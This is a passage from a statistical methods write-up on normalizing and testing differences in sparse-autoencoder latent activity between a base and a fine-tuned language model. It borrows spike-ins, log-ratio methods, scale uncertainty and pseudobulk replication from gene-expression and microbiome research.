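One-sided change biases the offset well before the limit. Suppose a fraction $u$ of latents rises by much more than the noise and none fall. The median of all the log fold changes is then the $0.5/(1-u)$ quantile of the unchanged latents' log fold changes. When $u$ is 30%, that is their 71st percentile instead of their median. If noise gives the unchanged latents a normal spread with a standard deviation of 0.5, the offset is wrong by about 0.28. This error is proportional to the standard deviation, so one-sided change does more harm when latents are rare and noisy.

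*A normalization strategy for comparing tag count data* (Kadota, Nishiyama and Shimizu, 2012) shows this gradual failure and a partial remedy. In the paper's simulation, 20% of genes changed fourfold, 90% of them in the same direction. The unchanged genes had a median log-ratio of 0.543 after scaling by total reads and 0.170 after TMM. The researchers then used the TMM result to identify and remove genes that had probably changed, and ran TMM again on the rest. This reduced the offset to 0.045, or about 3%. The second pass depends on the first being roughly right, so it can't correct a comparison in which most genes changed in the same direction.

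Suppose 60% of latents truly become 20% more active and the other 40% don't change. The median ratio is 1.2, so the median of ratios treats the rise as a difference in scale and divides it out. An unweighted TMM gives a scale factor between 1 and 1.2, because a quarter of the latents left after trimming are unchanged and three-quarters have risen.

| Latents | True change | After the median of ratios | After unweighted TMM |
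|---|---|---|---|
| 60% that rose | +20% | 0% | +5% |
| 40% that did not change | 0% | −17% | −13% |

A researcher would report that fine-tuning had weakened 40% of the latents, when it had weakened none. If the noise is small, a histogram of the log fold changes has two peaks. This is a useful warning, but the histogram doesn't show which peak contains the unchanged latents.

### When a cell raises nearly all its genes

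Biologists encountered this failure with c-Myc, a protein that controls the activity of other genes and is overabundant in many cancers. A 2012 study of lymphoma cells reported that extra c-Myc increased the expression of nearly every gene that was already active. Sequencing the same amount of RNA from each sample would hide such a rise, because each gene's share of the total RNA stays about the same.

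In *Revisiting Global Gene Expression Analysis*, Lovén, Orlando and colleagues (2012) warned that standard assumptions can lead biologists to misread global changes of this kind. They proposed adding external controls called spike-ins. As Evans and colleagues describe it, the laboratory adds synthetic RNA in proportion to the number of cells, so the amount per cell is known and constant. If the spike-in's share of the reads falls by half, the cells' own RNA per cell has roughly doubled. The analysis fits a correction curve to the spike-ins alone and applies it to all genes. According to *The Influence of the Global Gene Expression Shift on Downstream Analyses*, the spike-ins in Lovén's data showed that cells with high c-Myc had two to three times the overall expression of cells with low c-Myc.

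The strength of the c-Myc effect is less certain. Lewis, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Replication Study*, repeated parts of the original experiment with two batches of the serum that feeds the cells. Total RNA per cell rose 1.14-fold with the first batch (not statistically significant) and 1.43-fold with the second, compared with 1.29-fold in the original. With the first batch, expression rose in 68% of the initially active genes within 24 hours, compared with 96% in the original. Later studies also suggest that c-Myc regulates particular genes and that the general rise follows indirectly. But a method that centers on the typical gene would hide a general rise whatever its cause.

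An analyst who doesn't suspect a global change will see little sign in the corrected data that one has been removed. *A complete statistical model for calibration of RNA-seq counts using external spike-ins* demonstrates this on yeast whose total RNA differed between growth conditions. After normalization by the median, the differences in typical expression between conditions had almost disappeared.

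Robinson and Oshlack point out that small errors in the amount of spike-in added will bias the factor, and that the spike-ins in one published dataset would have given unrealistic values. They preferred to estimate the factor from the genes themselves. *Assessing the reliability of spike-in normalization* acknowledges such criticisms but notes that single-cell studies have no general alternative to spike-ins when most genes may have changed.

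### Possible controls for language models

Controls are less essential for language models than for tissue, because a broad rise of 20% is visible in the raw activity per token when both models run on the same text and the dictionary has no fixed total. A control still helps the researcher decide whether the rise reflects more active concepts or just longer activation vectors. It would also help when the researcher has only shares or uses a TopK dictionary.

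According to Evans and colleagues, a control must not respond to the difference under study, and technical effects must influence it in the same way as everything else. Applying these conditions to latents is an argument by analogy that needs testing on real models.

Latents for punctuation or syntax are the obvious counterpart of housekeeping genes, since a model needs them for almost any text. But even well-established housekeeping genes can fail the first condition. *RNA-Seq Signatures Normalized by mRNA Abundance Allow Absolute Deconvolution* (Monaco, Lee et al., 2019) compared 29 types of immune cell and found that two commonly used housekeeping genes, GAPDH and ACTB, were more active in one major family of cells than in another. *SARS-CoV-2 nonstructural protein 1 suppresses host transcription* reports that a viral protein lowered the activity of the same two genes, so its experiments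 used spike-ins instead.

Chat-tuning teaches a model to use lists, headings and turn markers, so latents for colons or line breaks may well change too. Latents for commas inside ordinary sentences, or for matching a verb to its subject, are probably safer choices.

The second condition is also a concern, because longer activation vectors raise weak latents proportionally more than strong ones. If the reference set contained only strong latents, the correction would be too small for weak ones. The reference set should therefore cover the whole range of activity.

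The researcher also has to choose the reference set without looking at the comparison it will correct. Picking latents because their shares stayed the same guarantees a size factor of 1, whether or not there is any bias. Choosing them by their labels, or by results from a different pair of models, avoids this circularity. Existing software can use such a set directly. *Fertility Gene Introns Harbor Transposable Elements that Shape Y-Loop Architecture*, a fruit-fly study, calculated size factors from one chosen class of RNA and supplied them to DESeq2, which then skipped its own estimate.

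A closer counterpart of a spike-in would be a known signal injected into both models. A researcher could add a vector $\alpha\mathbf{v}$ to both models' activations on the same tokens, just before the encoder. With encoder direction $\mathbf{w}_i$ and bias $b_i$, latent $i$ then has the value

$$\mathbf{w}_i\cdot(\mathbf{x}+\alpha\mathbf{v}) + b_i = (\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{x} + b_i) + \alpha\,\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{v}$$

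The injection adds $\alpha\,\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{v}$ in both models, however long their own activation vectors are, so it can't reveal a difference in scale. The researcher has to measure that from the lengths of the vectors. The injection could, however, show how strongly latents compete in a TopK dictionary. If the same injected signal makes the top k on 90% of tokens in the base model but only 70% in the fine-tuned one, a weak natural latent is probably also less likely to make the top k in the fine-tuned model.

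Injecting the signal at an earlier layer would let the model process it, so the signal would pick up differences in scale. But fine-tuning may have changed that processing, in which case we would no longer know what signal reached the dictionary.

### When fine-tuning is too broad

Narrow fine-tuning on one task probably leaves most latents' overall activity nearly unchanged. Chat-tuning is riskier because it changes tone, format and the model's role in the conversation at once, and each change could slightly raise the activity of many latents.

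The available evidence is indirect. In Chen and colleagues' measurements of the Tulu 3 models, the average number of active latents fell by only 0.6% during post-training. This makes a large one-sided change in firing rates less likely, although large falls in a few very common latents could have offset small rises in thousands of others. In Gemma 2 2B, more latents were active in the chat version, so the typical log fold change could well be above zero. A size factor would remove this rise, which is appropriate if it comes from longer activation vectors but would hide a real change if the chat model uses more concepts.

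To check for a broad change in the model, the researcher can calculate the median ratio from raw activity per token on identical text, using a dictionary that has no fixed total. If most latents are unchanged and the activation vectors have the same typical length, the ratio should be close to 1. A ratio of 1.2 with equal lengths would point to a broad change, and the researcher should then report activity per token without dividing by the size factor.

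Another check is to remove the latents most likely to have changed and see whether the size factor moves. *Transcription dosage compensation does not occur in Down syndrome* removed the genes on chromosome 21, of which people with Down syndrome have an extra copy, and the size factors hardly moved. But that chromosome holds only about 1% of genes, and removing 1% of any list moves its median by at most half a percentile, so this result was almost guaranteed. For latents, calculating separate factors for common and rare latents, or for different kinds of text, would be more informative. If these factors differ clearly, no single factor fits the whole table.

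What counts as a change also depends on the question. Evans and colleagues define a gene's expression as its RNA per cell, but note that some experiments are about its share of the cell's total RNA. Similarly, if someone wants to know whether refusal takes up a larger share of a model's total activity, the uncorrected share is the right measure.

### Zeros in sparse tables

Both methods ignore latents with zeros, and sparse dictionaries produce many zeros. If the table has one column per model, a latent is excluded only if it never fires in one of the models. If it has one column per document, a single zero makes the latent's geometric mean zero, so the median of ratios can't use it. A latent that is active in 99% of documents, independently in each, has only about a 0.004% chance of being active in all 1,000. The size factor will therefore depend only on the few latents that fire on almost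 any text, such as those for whitespace.

Other fields with sparse counts have the same difficulty. *Statistical normalization methods in microbiome data with application to microbiome cancer research* notes that few kinds of bacteria are present in every sample. *Observation weights unlock bulk RNA-seq tools for zero inflation and single-cell applications* uses a DESeq2 option that calculates each gene's geometric mean from its positive counts only, so genes with some zeros stay in the calculation. *Pooling across cells to normalize single-cell RNA sequencing data* (Lun, Bach and Marioni, 2016) pools the counts from many cells. A researcher comparing models can do much the same by adding up the counts within large blocks of documents, using the same blocks for both models, before estimating the factors.

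Very rare latents can distort the median even when they have no zeros. A latent that fires once in each model has a ratio of 1, and ratios of such small counts can take few other values near 1. If most latents in the table are this rare, the median can be 1 even when the true factor is 0.8. Robinson and Oshlack's software lets the user set a lower limit on A to exclude such cases. A minimum number of firings, fixed before the analysis, would do the same for latents.

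## Measuring change with log-ratios

Log-ratios remove the effect of a fixed total by comparing latents within the same model, instead of estimating a size factor for each model. In the worked example with five latents, A was 400/300 = 1.33 times as active as B in the base model and 320/240 = 1.33 times as active in the fine-tuned one. The ratio stayed the same because the fixed total multiplied both activities by 0.8. But the result depends on which latent or group of latents the researcher chooses to compare against.

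### Why shares can mislead

The statistician John Aitchison developed this approach in a 1982 paper and a 1986 book, both titled *The Statistical Analysis of Compositional Data*. A composition is a list of positive parts that add up to a fixed total. The set of all possible compositions of $D$ latents is the simplex:

$$\mathcal{S}^D = \Big\{(p_1,\dots,p_D) : p_i > 0,\ \sum_i p_i = 1\Big\}$$

With three latents the simplex is a triangle, and each point in it is one way of dividing the activity among them.

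Correlations between shares are hard to interpret because the shares can't vary separately. Their sum never changes, so its covariance with any one share is zero. It follows that

$$\sum_{j\neq i}\operatorname{cov}(p_i,p_j) = -\operatorname{var}(p_i)$$

Because the shares sum to 1, every latent whose share varies must have a negative covariance with at least one other, even if the true activities are unrelated. Positive correlations can also result from using shares. Suppose latents P and Q both have an activity of about 100 in every document, while a third latent, R, varies from 0 to 200. When R rises, the shares of P and Q both fall, so P and Q look strongly correlated. If the researcher removes R and recalculates the shares, those of P and Q must sum to 1, and their correlation becomes exactly −1.

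Aitchison wanted methods that avoid such reversals. One of his principles, scale invariance, is that multiplying all the parts by the same number should not change the result. Another, subcompositional coherence, is that conclusions about some parts should not depend on which other parts the study included. *The statistical analysis of complete compositional data* (Greenacre and Erb, 2026) points out that Aitchison's own examples were mostly incomplete lists, such as household spending on only four groups of goods. It gives a similar case from marine biochemistry, where laboratories with better equipment identify more fatty acids, so the same acid's share differs between laboratories.

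Researchers who study latents often choose which ones to include, for example when they remove formatting latents before computing shares. In the worked example, A's share falls from 40% to 32% if E is in the table, but stays at 40.4% if it isn't. The ratio of A to B is the same either way.

### Additive, centered and isometric log-ratios

The additive log-ratio (ALR) compares each latent with one reference latent $r$:

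$$\operatorname{alr}_i = \log_2\frac{p_i}{p_r}$$

The change in log-ratio between the two models measures how much a latent changed relative to a reference latent. If the reference latent didn't change, this is also the latent's true log fold change. Greenacre and Erb show more generally that log-ratios to a part with constant abundance recover the log abundances of all the other parts up to a constant shift, which is the reasoning behind using a reference set.

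The centered log-ratio (CLR) uses the geometric mean of all the latents as the reference:

$$\operatorname{clr}_i = \log_2\frac{p_i}{g(p)}, \qquad g(p) = \Big(\prod_{j=1}^{D} p_j\Big)^{1/D}$$

The change in a latent's centered log-ratio (CLR) shows whether its share changed more or less than the average latent's. If $M_i$ is the log fold change in latent $i$'s share, its change in CLR is $M_i$ minus the mean of $M$ across all latents.

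The isometric log-ratio (ILR) compares groups. For a group $R$ of $r$ latents and a group $S$ of $s$ latents, it is

$$\operatorname{ilr}_{R,S} = \sqrt{\frac{rs}{r+s}}\;\log_2\frac{g(R)}{g(S)}$$

where $g$ is now the geometric mean within each group. A full set of these has $D-1$ values, which the researcher gets by splitting the latents into two groups, then splitting each group again until every latent is alone. The square root ensures that distances between compositions stay the same as with the CLR.

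Additive and centered log-ratios, like size factors, subtract one number from every latent's log fold change. In the worked example, the choice of number makes a large difference:

| Reference | Number subtracted | Result for A to D | Result for E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total activity (plain shares) | 0 | −0.32 | 4.38 |
| Latent A (additive) | −0.32 | 0 | 4.70 |
| Latent E (additive) | 4.38 | −4.70 | 0 |
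| Geometric mean of all five (centered) | 0.62 | −0.94 | 3.76 |
| Median of ratios | −0.32 | 0 | 4.70 |

The additive log-ratio gives the true changes when A is the reference. When E is the reference, the other four latents appear to have almost stopped activating after fine-tuning. The centered log-ratio does worse than plain shares here, because E's large rise increases the mean that the other latents are measured against.

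This pull is almost zero in a large dictionary when only one latent changes. If E were the only latent of 16,000 to change, it would move the mean by 4.70/16,000, or about 0.0003. The pull is larger when many latents change in the same direction. If 30% of latents doubled and the rest stayed the same, the mean would rise by 0.3 and every unchanged latent would appear to fall by 0.3. Trimming the mean or using the median reduces this error but, as with size factors, doesn't remove it.

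The CLR's mean counts every latent equally, however active it is. This protects it from a few very active latents, which can distort shares by moving the total. But it also means that thousands of rare latents, whose log fold changes are mostly noise, largely determine the reference.

For isometric log-ratios, the natural first split in the example is E against the other four parts. The change is $\sqrt{4/5} \times 4.70 = 4.20$, and the remaining splits show no change. With thousands of latents, an analyst would have to choose thousands of splits, and few would be meaningful. *GeoCoDA* (2023) cites a reappraisal of Aitchison's work which concluded that good practice doesn't require isometric log-ratios. Greenacre and Erb prefer to sum the parts in each group and take the log of the ratio of the sums. For latents, the ratio could be the summed activity of all refusal latents divided by that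 of all syntax latents, which is easier to explain than a ratio of geometric means.

### Zeros and pseudocounts

A log-ratio is undefined if either part is zero, and most latents are zero on most text. *GeoCoDA* calls zeros the thorniest issue in the field, even though it estimates that they make up only about 5% of values in typical geochemical data. In a table of latents with one column per document, far more than half of the entries could be zero.

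The usual fix is to add a small number, a pseudocount, to every count before taking logarithms. For common latents the choice of number is harmless, but for rare ones it can determine the result. Suppose a latent never fires in the base model and fires three times in the fine-tuned one:

| Pseudocount | Calculation | Log fold change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | log₂(4/1) | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | log₂(3.5/0.5) | 2.8 |
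| 0.01 | log₂(3.01/0.01) | 8.2 |

A latent that rose from 10,000 firings to 40,000 has a log fold change of 2.0. With a pseudocount of 0.5 or 0.01, a latent that fired three times in the fine-tuned model and never in the base model would rank above it. But if a latent is equally likely to fire in either model, three firings will all occur in the fine-tuned model one time in eight.

Pseudocounts also affect latents that have no zeros, because the CLR subtracts the mean log count of all latents. Suppose fine-tuning silences 5% of latents, each of which used to fire 20 times. With a pseudocount of 0.5, this lowers the mean by 0.27, so unchanged latents appear to rise by 0.27. With a pseudocount of 0.01, they appear to rise by 0.55.

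Scale invariance also fails. Suppose half of the latents never fire in either model, and the fine-tuned model's counts come from twice as much text. The counts of the other half double, while the silent latents stay at the pseudocount. The mean log count rises by 0.5 instead of 1, so the active latents appear to have risen by 0.5 and the silent ones to have fallen by 0.5.

The simplest remedy is to filter out rare latents before the analysis. The rule must not depend on the difference under study, so it should use the number of firings in both models combined. Microbiome researchers often drop any type of bacteria found in fewer than 10% of samples, but that threshold would be far too strict for latents. The apology latent in the first toy example fires in only 10% to 15% of documents, and a latent for a backdoor trigger might fire in one document in ten thousand. Even a mild filter can remove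 the latent an auditor most wants to find, so it makes sense to list separately any latent that fires in only one model.

Bayesian replacement treats each count as uncertain evidence about a rate that is small but not zero. A common version adds 0.5 to each count, then draws many plausible sets of shares from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over shares that sum to 1. For the latent with 0 and 3 firings, the drawn log fold changes would average about 4.4 with a standard deviation of about 3.3. For a latent with 1,000 and 3,000 firings, they would average 1.6 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The standard deviation shows how reliable each estimate is, which a plain pseudocount doesn't.

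The drawback is that the added counts can outweigh the data when the sample is small. With 16,000 latents, adding 0.5 to each one adds 8,000 firings. A document of 300 tokens with 50 active latents per token has only 15,000 real firings, so about a third of the total would be artificial. With 200,000 tokens, there would be 10 million real firings, and the added 8,000 would hardly matter. This is a good reason to sum counts over large blocks of documents before adding 0.5.

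A third option is to pool latents with related meanings, since a group is much less likely than a single latent to have a count of zero. But pooling hides changes inside the group. Galichin and colleagues found that base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B use mostly different latents for refusal, and a pooled refusal count might not show this difference.

None of these remedies suits a latent that can't fire in one of the models. *Testing for a common subspace in compositional datasets with structural zeros* (2025) argues against replacing zeros when there are many of them, especially when they are structural, meaning the true value is zero. For such a latent, "absent in the base model" is more accurate than any log fold change.

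### ALDEx2, ANCOM and reference frames

Several programs for sequencing data combine log-ratios with statistical tests. They all need several samples from each group. For language models, each sample could be a block of documents. The programs' track record comes from data on bacteria and genes, so using them on latents is an extrapolation.

ALDEx2 applies the CLR to each of the Dirichlet draws described above, tests every feature for a difference between the groups, and averages the p-values over the draws. A rare feature varies so much from draw to draw that it seldom reaches significance.

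ANCOM avoids choosing a single reference by testing each feature's log-ratio with every other feature and counting the significant results, a count called W. In the worked example, given enough data, E would have a W of 4 because it changed relative to all four other features. A to D would each have a W of 1 because they changed only relative to E. A cut-off on W then separates E from the rest. This works as long as most features keep the same ratios to each other, but a dictionary of 16,000 latents has about 128 million pairs to test.

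*Analysis of compositions of microbiomes with bias correction* replaces the pairs with a regression, in a method called ANCOM-BC. *Analysis of microbial compositions* gives the model as

$$y_{ij} = d_j + \beta_i^{\top} x_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $y_{ij}$ is the log of the observed count of feature $i$ in sample $j$, $x_j$ describes the sample (here, which model it came from), and $\beta_i$ is the change of interest. The offset $d_j$ is the same for all features in a sample, and the method estimates it from the data. It has the same role as the logarithm of a size factor, so ANCOM-BC is closer to the methods of the previous section than its name suggests. According to *LinDA*, ANCOM-BC is slow on large datasets and can't handle paired samples, although *Analysis of microbial compositions* says that its regression framework allows repeated measurements. Anyone who runs two models on the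 same documents has paired samples and should check this before using it.

Morton, Marotz and colleagues (2019), in *Establishing microbial composition measurement standards with reference frames*, suggest ranking features by relative change without claiming that any single one rose or fell. A fixed total shifts every log fold change by the same unknown amount, so it doesn't alter their order. To claim that a feature rose or fell, the researcher has to name a reference frame, meaning the feature or group in the denominator of the log-ratio.

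They tested this on 32 saliva samples that volunteers gave before and after brushing their teeth. They also used a machine to count the cells in each sample, which showed that brushing had clearly lowered the total. The bacterium *Actinomyces* rose significantly as a share of the total, and *Haemophilus* fell significantly. In actual numbers, only *Haemophilus* changed significantly, and it fell. Across all the bacteria, the p-values from shares and from actual numbers were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.09. The ratio of *Actinomyces* to *Haemophilus* gave identical results with both kinds of data because the total cancels.

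Other log-ratio methods did less well on the same samples. ALDEx2 found no changes, despite the large fall in cell numbers. ANCOM found several, including one in *Veillonella* that the cell counts didn't support.

A researcher who only wants the 50 latents that rose most doesn't need a correction, because the log fold changes of raw activities, of shares and of CLR values all give the same list. But many researchers rank latents by the size of the change in either direction, and a shift can alter that order. With a shift of −0.32, a true rise of 1.0 becomes 0.68 and a true fall of 0.8 becomes 1.12, so the smaller change ranks first. Even the list of largest rises can differ between measures for TopK dictionaries, because their latents don't all shift by the same amount.

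### Treating the scale as uncertain

In *Scale Reliant Inference*, Nixon, Letourneau and colleagues (2022) explain the general cause of ALDEx2's failure on the saliva samples. They split any system into its composition (the shares) and its scale (the total). In the notation used here, the true log fold change of latent $i$ is $M_i + \Delta$, where $\Delta = \log_2(S^F/S^B)$ compares the two models' true totals. Nixon and colleagues prove that no method using shares alone can estimate the true change without bias, converge on it with more data, or give a confidence interval with guaranteed coverage.

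A researcher who reads a change in CLR as a true change has therefore assumed a value for $\Delta$, namely

$$\Delta = -\frac{1}{D}\sum_{j} M_j$$

In the worked example, this formula gives −0.62, but the true value is +0.32. The difference, 0.94, is the error in every CLR result in the table above.

As with the bias in shares, more data makes this error more likely to be statistically significant. Nixon and colleagues simulated 20 types of bacteria, four of which an antibiotic reduced. With 20 samples, over 60% of the changes reported by ALDEx2 and DESeq2 were false. With many more samples, the figure reached 80%, which means both programs reported all 20 types as changed. This is a hard case because a fifth of the types changed in the same direction. In a dictionary where fine-tuning changes a few dozen latents out of thousands, the bias would be far smaller and would take much more data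 to become significant.

They replace the hidden assumption with an explicit range of values. Each simulated draw of the shares is paired with a random draw of the scale from a normal distribution that the researcher specifies. The result then includes both sampling error and uncertainty about the scale, and only the sampling error shrinks with more data. In the simulation, a standard deviation of just over 0.2 on the log scale removed all the false positives and kept three of the four real changes.

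The researcher can also use what is known about the system. Nixon and colleagues ran eight artificial guts, each started with 100 mL of fecal slurry in 400 mL of growth medium, and compared day 1 with day 14. From the volumes, they guessed that the total number of bacteria would grow about fourfold. With that guess, the method agreed completely with a benchmark based on measured cell counts. This agreement is limited evidence for the method, since the benchmark used the same model for the shares and differed only in the scale. The results from ALDEx2 and DESeq2, which found only 14% and 18% of the changes, are more informative. Most of the bacteria had grown, and both programs treated the growth of a typical type as no change.

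Dos Santos, Murariu and colleagues (2026), in *Not every gene is special*, measured how much this protection reduces the ability to detect real changes. They took 11 real sequencing datasets, shuffled the group labels to remove any true differences, and planted changes in 5% of the features. Adding scale uncertainty to ALDEx2 and its faster successor, ALDEx3, sharply reduced false discoveries. At the higher settings the false discovery rate fell below 5%, but in some datasets ALDEx2 then found fewer than half of the planted changes. In real breast-cancer data, the highest setting dropped *ERBB2* and *KRAS*, two genes with known roles in cancer, from the results despite a twofold difference in expression.

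The planted changes went up about as often as down, so they probably didn't shift the overall scale much. The benefit may have come mainly from requiring larger changes for significance. For ALDEx3, each extra 0.1 of uncertainty raised the smallest significant log fold change by about 0.16. The paper also reports that false discovery rates rose when only larger planted changes counted as real. The rates had to rise, because that rule lowers the number of true positives without changing the number of false positives, though the paper calls the result counterintuitive.

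The raw total is usually available for language models, so the remaining uncertainty is how much of a rise in it comes from longer activation vectors. In the worked example, the raw total grew by 25%, so $\Delta$ lies between 0 (if none of that growth is real) and 0.32 (if all of it is). The true change in A is then between −0.32 and 0, and the true change in E is between 4.38 and 4.70. E rose across this whole range, but whether A fell depends on how much of the growth is real.

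### How much the choice of method matters

Nearing, Douglas and colleagues (2022), in *Microbiome differential abundance methods produce different results across 38 datasets*, ran 14 methods on the same data, 9,405 samples in all. Each dataset had two groups, and each method reported which types of bacteria differed between them. These are the average percentages of types that some of the methods reported:

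| Method | No filter | Types in under 10% of samples removed |
|---|---|---|
| ANCOM-II (a version of ANCOM) | 0.8% | 3.8% |
| edgeR | 12.4% | 32.5% |
| CLR with a Wilcoxon rank test | 30.7% | 25.4% |
| limma voom with a variant of TMM | 40.5% | 27.3% |

Without a filter, ALDEx2 reported 1.4% of types, nearly as few as ANCOM-II. Filtering increased agreement between the methods. On average, the share of a method's reported types that nearly all the other methods also reported rose from 17% to 39%.

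Real data don't come with correct answers, so we can't tell from these figures which method is right. Nearing and colleagues therefore also split samples from a single group at random, so that any reported difference was likely to be false. ALDEx2 reported no differences in the unfiltered data. The CLR with a rank test usually did well too, but in some random splits it reported almost every type as different. In those splits the two halves happened to differ in sequencing depth, and the geometric mean differed with it. We would expect this if zeros and pseudocounts had broken scale invariance, as in the example with twice as much text. Anyone who applies the CLR to latents should therefore use the same amount of text for both models.

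ALDEx2 and ANCOM-II are cautious, so they can miss real differences. In a dataset on inflammatory bowel disease, several other methods found bacteria that separated patients from controls well, while these two found none. Nearing and colleagues recommend running several methods and trusting the results they share. This is sensible, but methods that share an assumption can all make the same mistake. For example, TMM, the median of ratios and the CLR would all hide a rise that affected most latents.

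Log-ratio methods don't always perform best. In *Elementary methods provide more replicable results in microbial differential abundance analysis*, Pelto, Auranen and colleagues (2025) compared 14 methods on data from 53 studies and judged them by whether their findings held up in other data. Simple methods did better. Replication is a useful test, but a bias that affects every study in the same way will replicate too.

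### Whether latents need log-ratios

Statisticians disagree about how far Aitchison's principles apply. The stricter view is that any data with a fixed sum need log-ratios. *A critical comparison of handling zeros in high-dimensional compositional count data* (2026) calls conventional methods "inappropriate" for such data, because those methods don't account for the dependence between the parts.

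Greenacre, who has written a textbook on log-ratio methods, and Erb now argue that this goes too far. Their main example is the 24 hours of a day. The total is fixed, so the list of activities is complete and coherence with a longer list doesn't matter. If people who work more sleep less, the negative correlation is a real trade-off, not an artifact. Their own results are mixed. Log-ratios were slightly better for modeling how people's health relates to their use of time, while plain shares were better for modeling where fish live from what they eat.

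Firth and Sammut (2023), in *Analysis of composition on the original scale of measurement*, object to requiring coherence of the data, partly because this rules out zeros. They would rather require it of the model that describes the data. Nixon and colleagues object instead that Aitchison's principles leave out what the researcher wants to know. A CLR analysis can satisfy scale invariance and still be wrong about whether a latent became more active.

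A dictionary of latents fits both descriptions. For two models and one dictionary, the list of latents is complete, and a TopK dictionary's k places per token are much like the hours of a day. But researchers could have trained many other dictionaries, and a larger one would divide the same activity differently. Coherence therefore matters most when a researcher compares results across dictionaries or removes latents before computing shares.

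Greenacre and Erb's own rule, which is more practical than either position, is that log-ratios are necessary when the relevant total is unclear and optional when it is known. If the raw totals are available, they suggest adding a filler part that brings every sample up to the largest total. In the worked example, the base model has a total of 1,000, so it would get a filler of 250. A's share would then be 400/1,250 = 32% in both models, which avoids the bias without using logarithms.

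By this rule, latents need log-ratios less often than bacteria do:

| Statistic | Are log-ratios the right tool? |
|---|---|
| Shares, with the raw totals lost | Yes |
| Shares, with the raw totals available | Optional, since the researcher can undo the division |
| Mean activation or firing rate per token, no fixed total | Optional, but they help to remove a general rise in activity |
| Firing rate per token, TopK dictionary | Only partly, because displaced latents don't fall in proportion |
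| Firing rate per document | No, because these rates don't share a total |
| Crosscoder activations | No, because both models share one activation per latent |

If the rise in the third row comes from longer activation vectors, log-ratios wouldn't remove all of it, because longer vectors don't raise all latents in proportion. Document rates have a different problem, since no latent's rate can exceed 100%. A latent that fires in 90% of documents can't double its rate, however much more active it becomes, so its log fold change isn't comparable with that of a rare latent.

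## Choosing the unit of replication and a null comparison

A difference between two models can still be due to chance after the scale is corrected. How likely that is depends on the number of independent observations, which is usually far smaller than the number of tokens.

### Why tokens are not independent

Latents fire in clusters, so the fifty-first firing of a legal-language latent in one contract adds little to what a researcher knows about how often it fires in general. Counting such repeated measurements as independent is pseudoreplication. The standard SAE objective makes a similar assumption, because it treats latents as independent from one token to the next (*Priors in Time*, 2025). In real text, they are not independent. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that past latent activations help reconstruct a model's later hidden states, but only in natural sequences.

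Suppose each document has $m$ tokens, and let $r$ be the correlation between a latent's firing on one token and its firing on another token of the same document. The variance of the average firing rate is then larger than for independent tokens by a factor known as the design effect:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\,r$$

Suppose a sample has 1,000 documents of 500 tokens each, and the correlation between tokens in the same document is 0.05, an invented value. The design effect is 1 + 499 × 0.05 = 25.95, so the 500,000 tokens carry about as much information as 19,000 independent ones, and the true standard error is 5.1 times the naive one. For a latent that fires on 1% of tokens, a correlation of 0.05 means that the underlying firing rate varies between documents with a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points, which is plausible if the latent is tied to a topic.

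If two models write separate sets of documents like these, a test that treats tokens as independent will show a significant change in an unchanged latent about 70% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Doubling the length of the documents raises the effective number of tokens only from about 19,300 to 19,600, while doubling the number of documents doubles it.

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) measured the same effect on benchmark questions. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and allowing for the shared passages made the standard error 3.05 times larger. For RACE-H, another reading test, the factor was only 1.10. The correction therefore has to be estimated from the data, and it will probably be larger for a topic latent than for a comma latent.

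Some model diffs still use tokens as the unit of replication. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) looked for latents in language models adapted to handle images that fire more on one kind of question, such as spatial questions, than on general ones. They used Fisher's exact test on token counts, which assumes that tokens are independent. But they also required a gap of at least five percentage points and an odds ratio of at least 3, and these cut-offs probably did more than the test to exclude chance differences.

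### What happened when biologists counted cells

Single-cell sequencing data have a similar structure, with thousands of cells from each of a few animals or patients. *Confronting false discoveries in single-cell differential expression* (Squair, Gautier and colleagues, 2021) compared 14 statistical methods on 18 datasets, each with a reference answer from conventional sequencing of the same purified cell type. The six best methods all added up the data from each individual's cells before testing, an approach called pseudobulk.

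The choice of unit mattered more than the choice of test. The same six methods lost their advantage when the team ran them on single cells, and also when the team added up random groups of cells, ignoring which individual each cell came from.

They then split untreated samples at random into two groups, so there was no treatment effect to find. Methods that compared single cells still identified hundreds of genes as changed. In simulations, adding cells increased these false findings, while adding individuals reduced them. The false findings were mostly genes that varied a lot between individuals, and very active genes were especially likely to be misidentified.

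In mice with spinal injuries, the team used a separate laboratory technique to check genes that only one of two methods had reported. The team confirmed five of six genes from the pseudobulk method, but only three of 13 from the cell-level method. Murphy and Skene (2022) found in *A balanced measure shows superior performance of pseudobulk methods* that pseudobulk also did better than mixed models, which estimate variation within and between individuals separately.

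For latents, the counterpart of pseudobulk is to sum each latent's firings within a document and treat the document as one observation. Interpretability code often shuffles tokens from many documents together, and averaging over shuffled batches would repeat the random-groups mistake, so the code needs to record which document each token came from.

If the documents come in groups, the group is the unit of replication. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, asks models 30 questions about a trait such as self-interest, each in six paraphrases. Because answers to paraphrases of one question are correlated, Kaplan counts the 180 prompts as 30 observations.

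### Pairing the models on the same prompts

Documents vary a great deal in how often they activate a latent, but much of this variation cancels if both models process the same ones. Let $\sigma_B$ and $\sigma_F$ be the standard deviations of the latent's firing rate across documents in the base and fine-tuned models, and $\rho$ the correlation between the two models' rates. With $n$ documents, the average difference $\bar d$ has variance

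$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar d) = \frac{\sigma_B^2 + \sigma_F^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_B\,\sigma_F}{n}$$

If the standard deviations are equal, pairing reduces the variance by the fraction $\rho$, so a correlation of 0.5 halves it. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of one third for this case, but Miller's own formula gives one half.)

In the example above, suppose the latent's firing rate rises from 1.0% to 1.1%. With separate documents for each model, the standard error of the difference is about 0.10 percentage points, as large as the rise itself, so the rise can't be distinguished from noise. With the same documents and a correlation of 0.9, which seems reasonable for a model and its fine-tuned version on identical text, the standard error falls to 0.03 percentage points, and the rise is about three times that.

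Pairing by prompt also helps when each model writes its own answers, but random sampling lowers the correlation between their scores. Averaging several answers per prompt removes some of this randomness. In one of Miller's examples, a second answer per question reduced the variance by a third, but no number of answers could reduce it by more than two-thirds. After a few answers per prompt, adding more prompts is a better use of computation.

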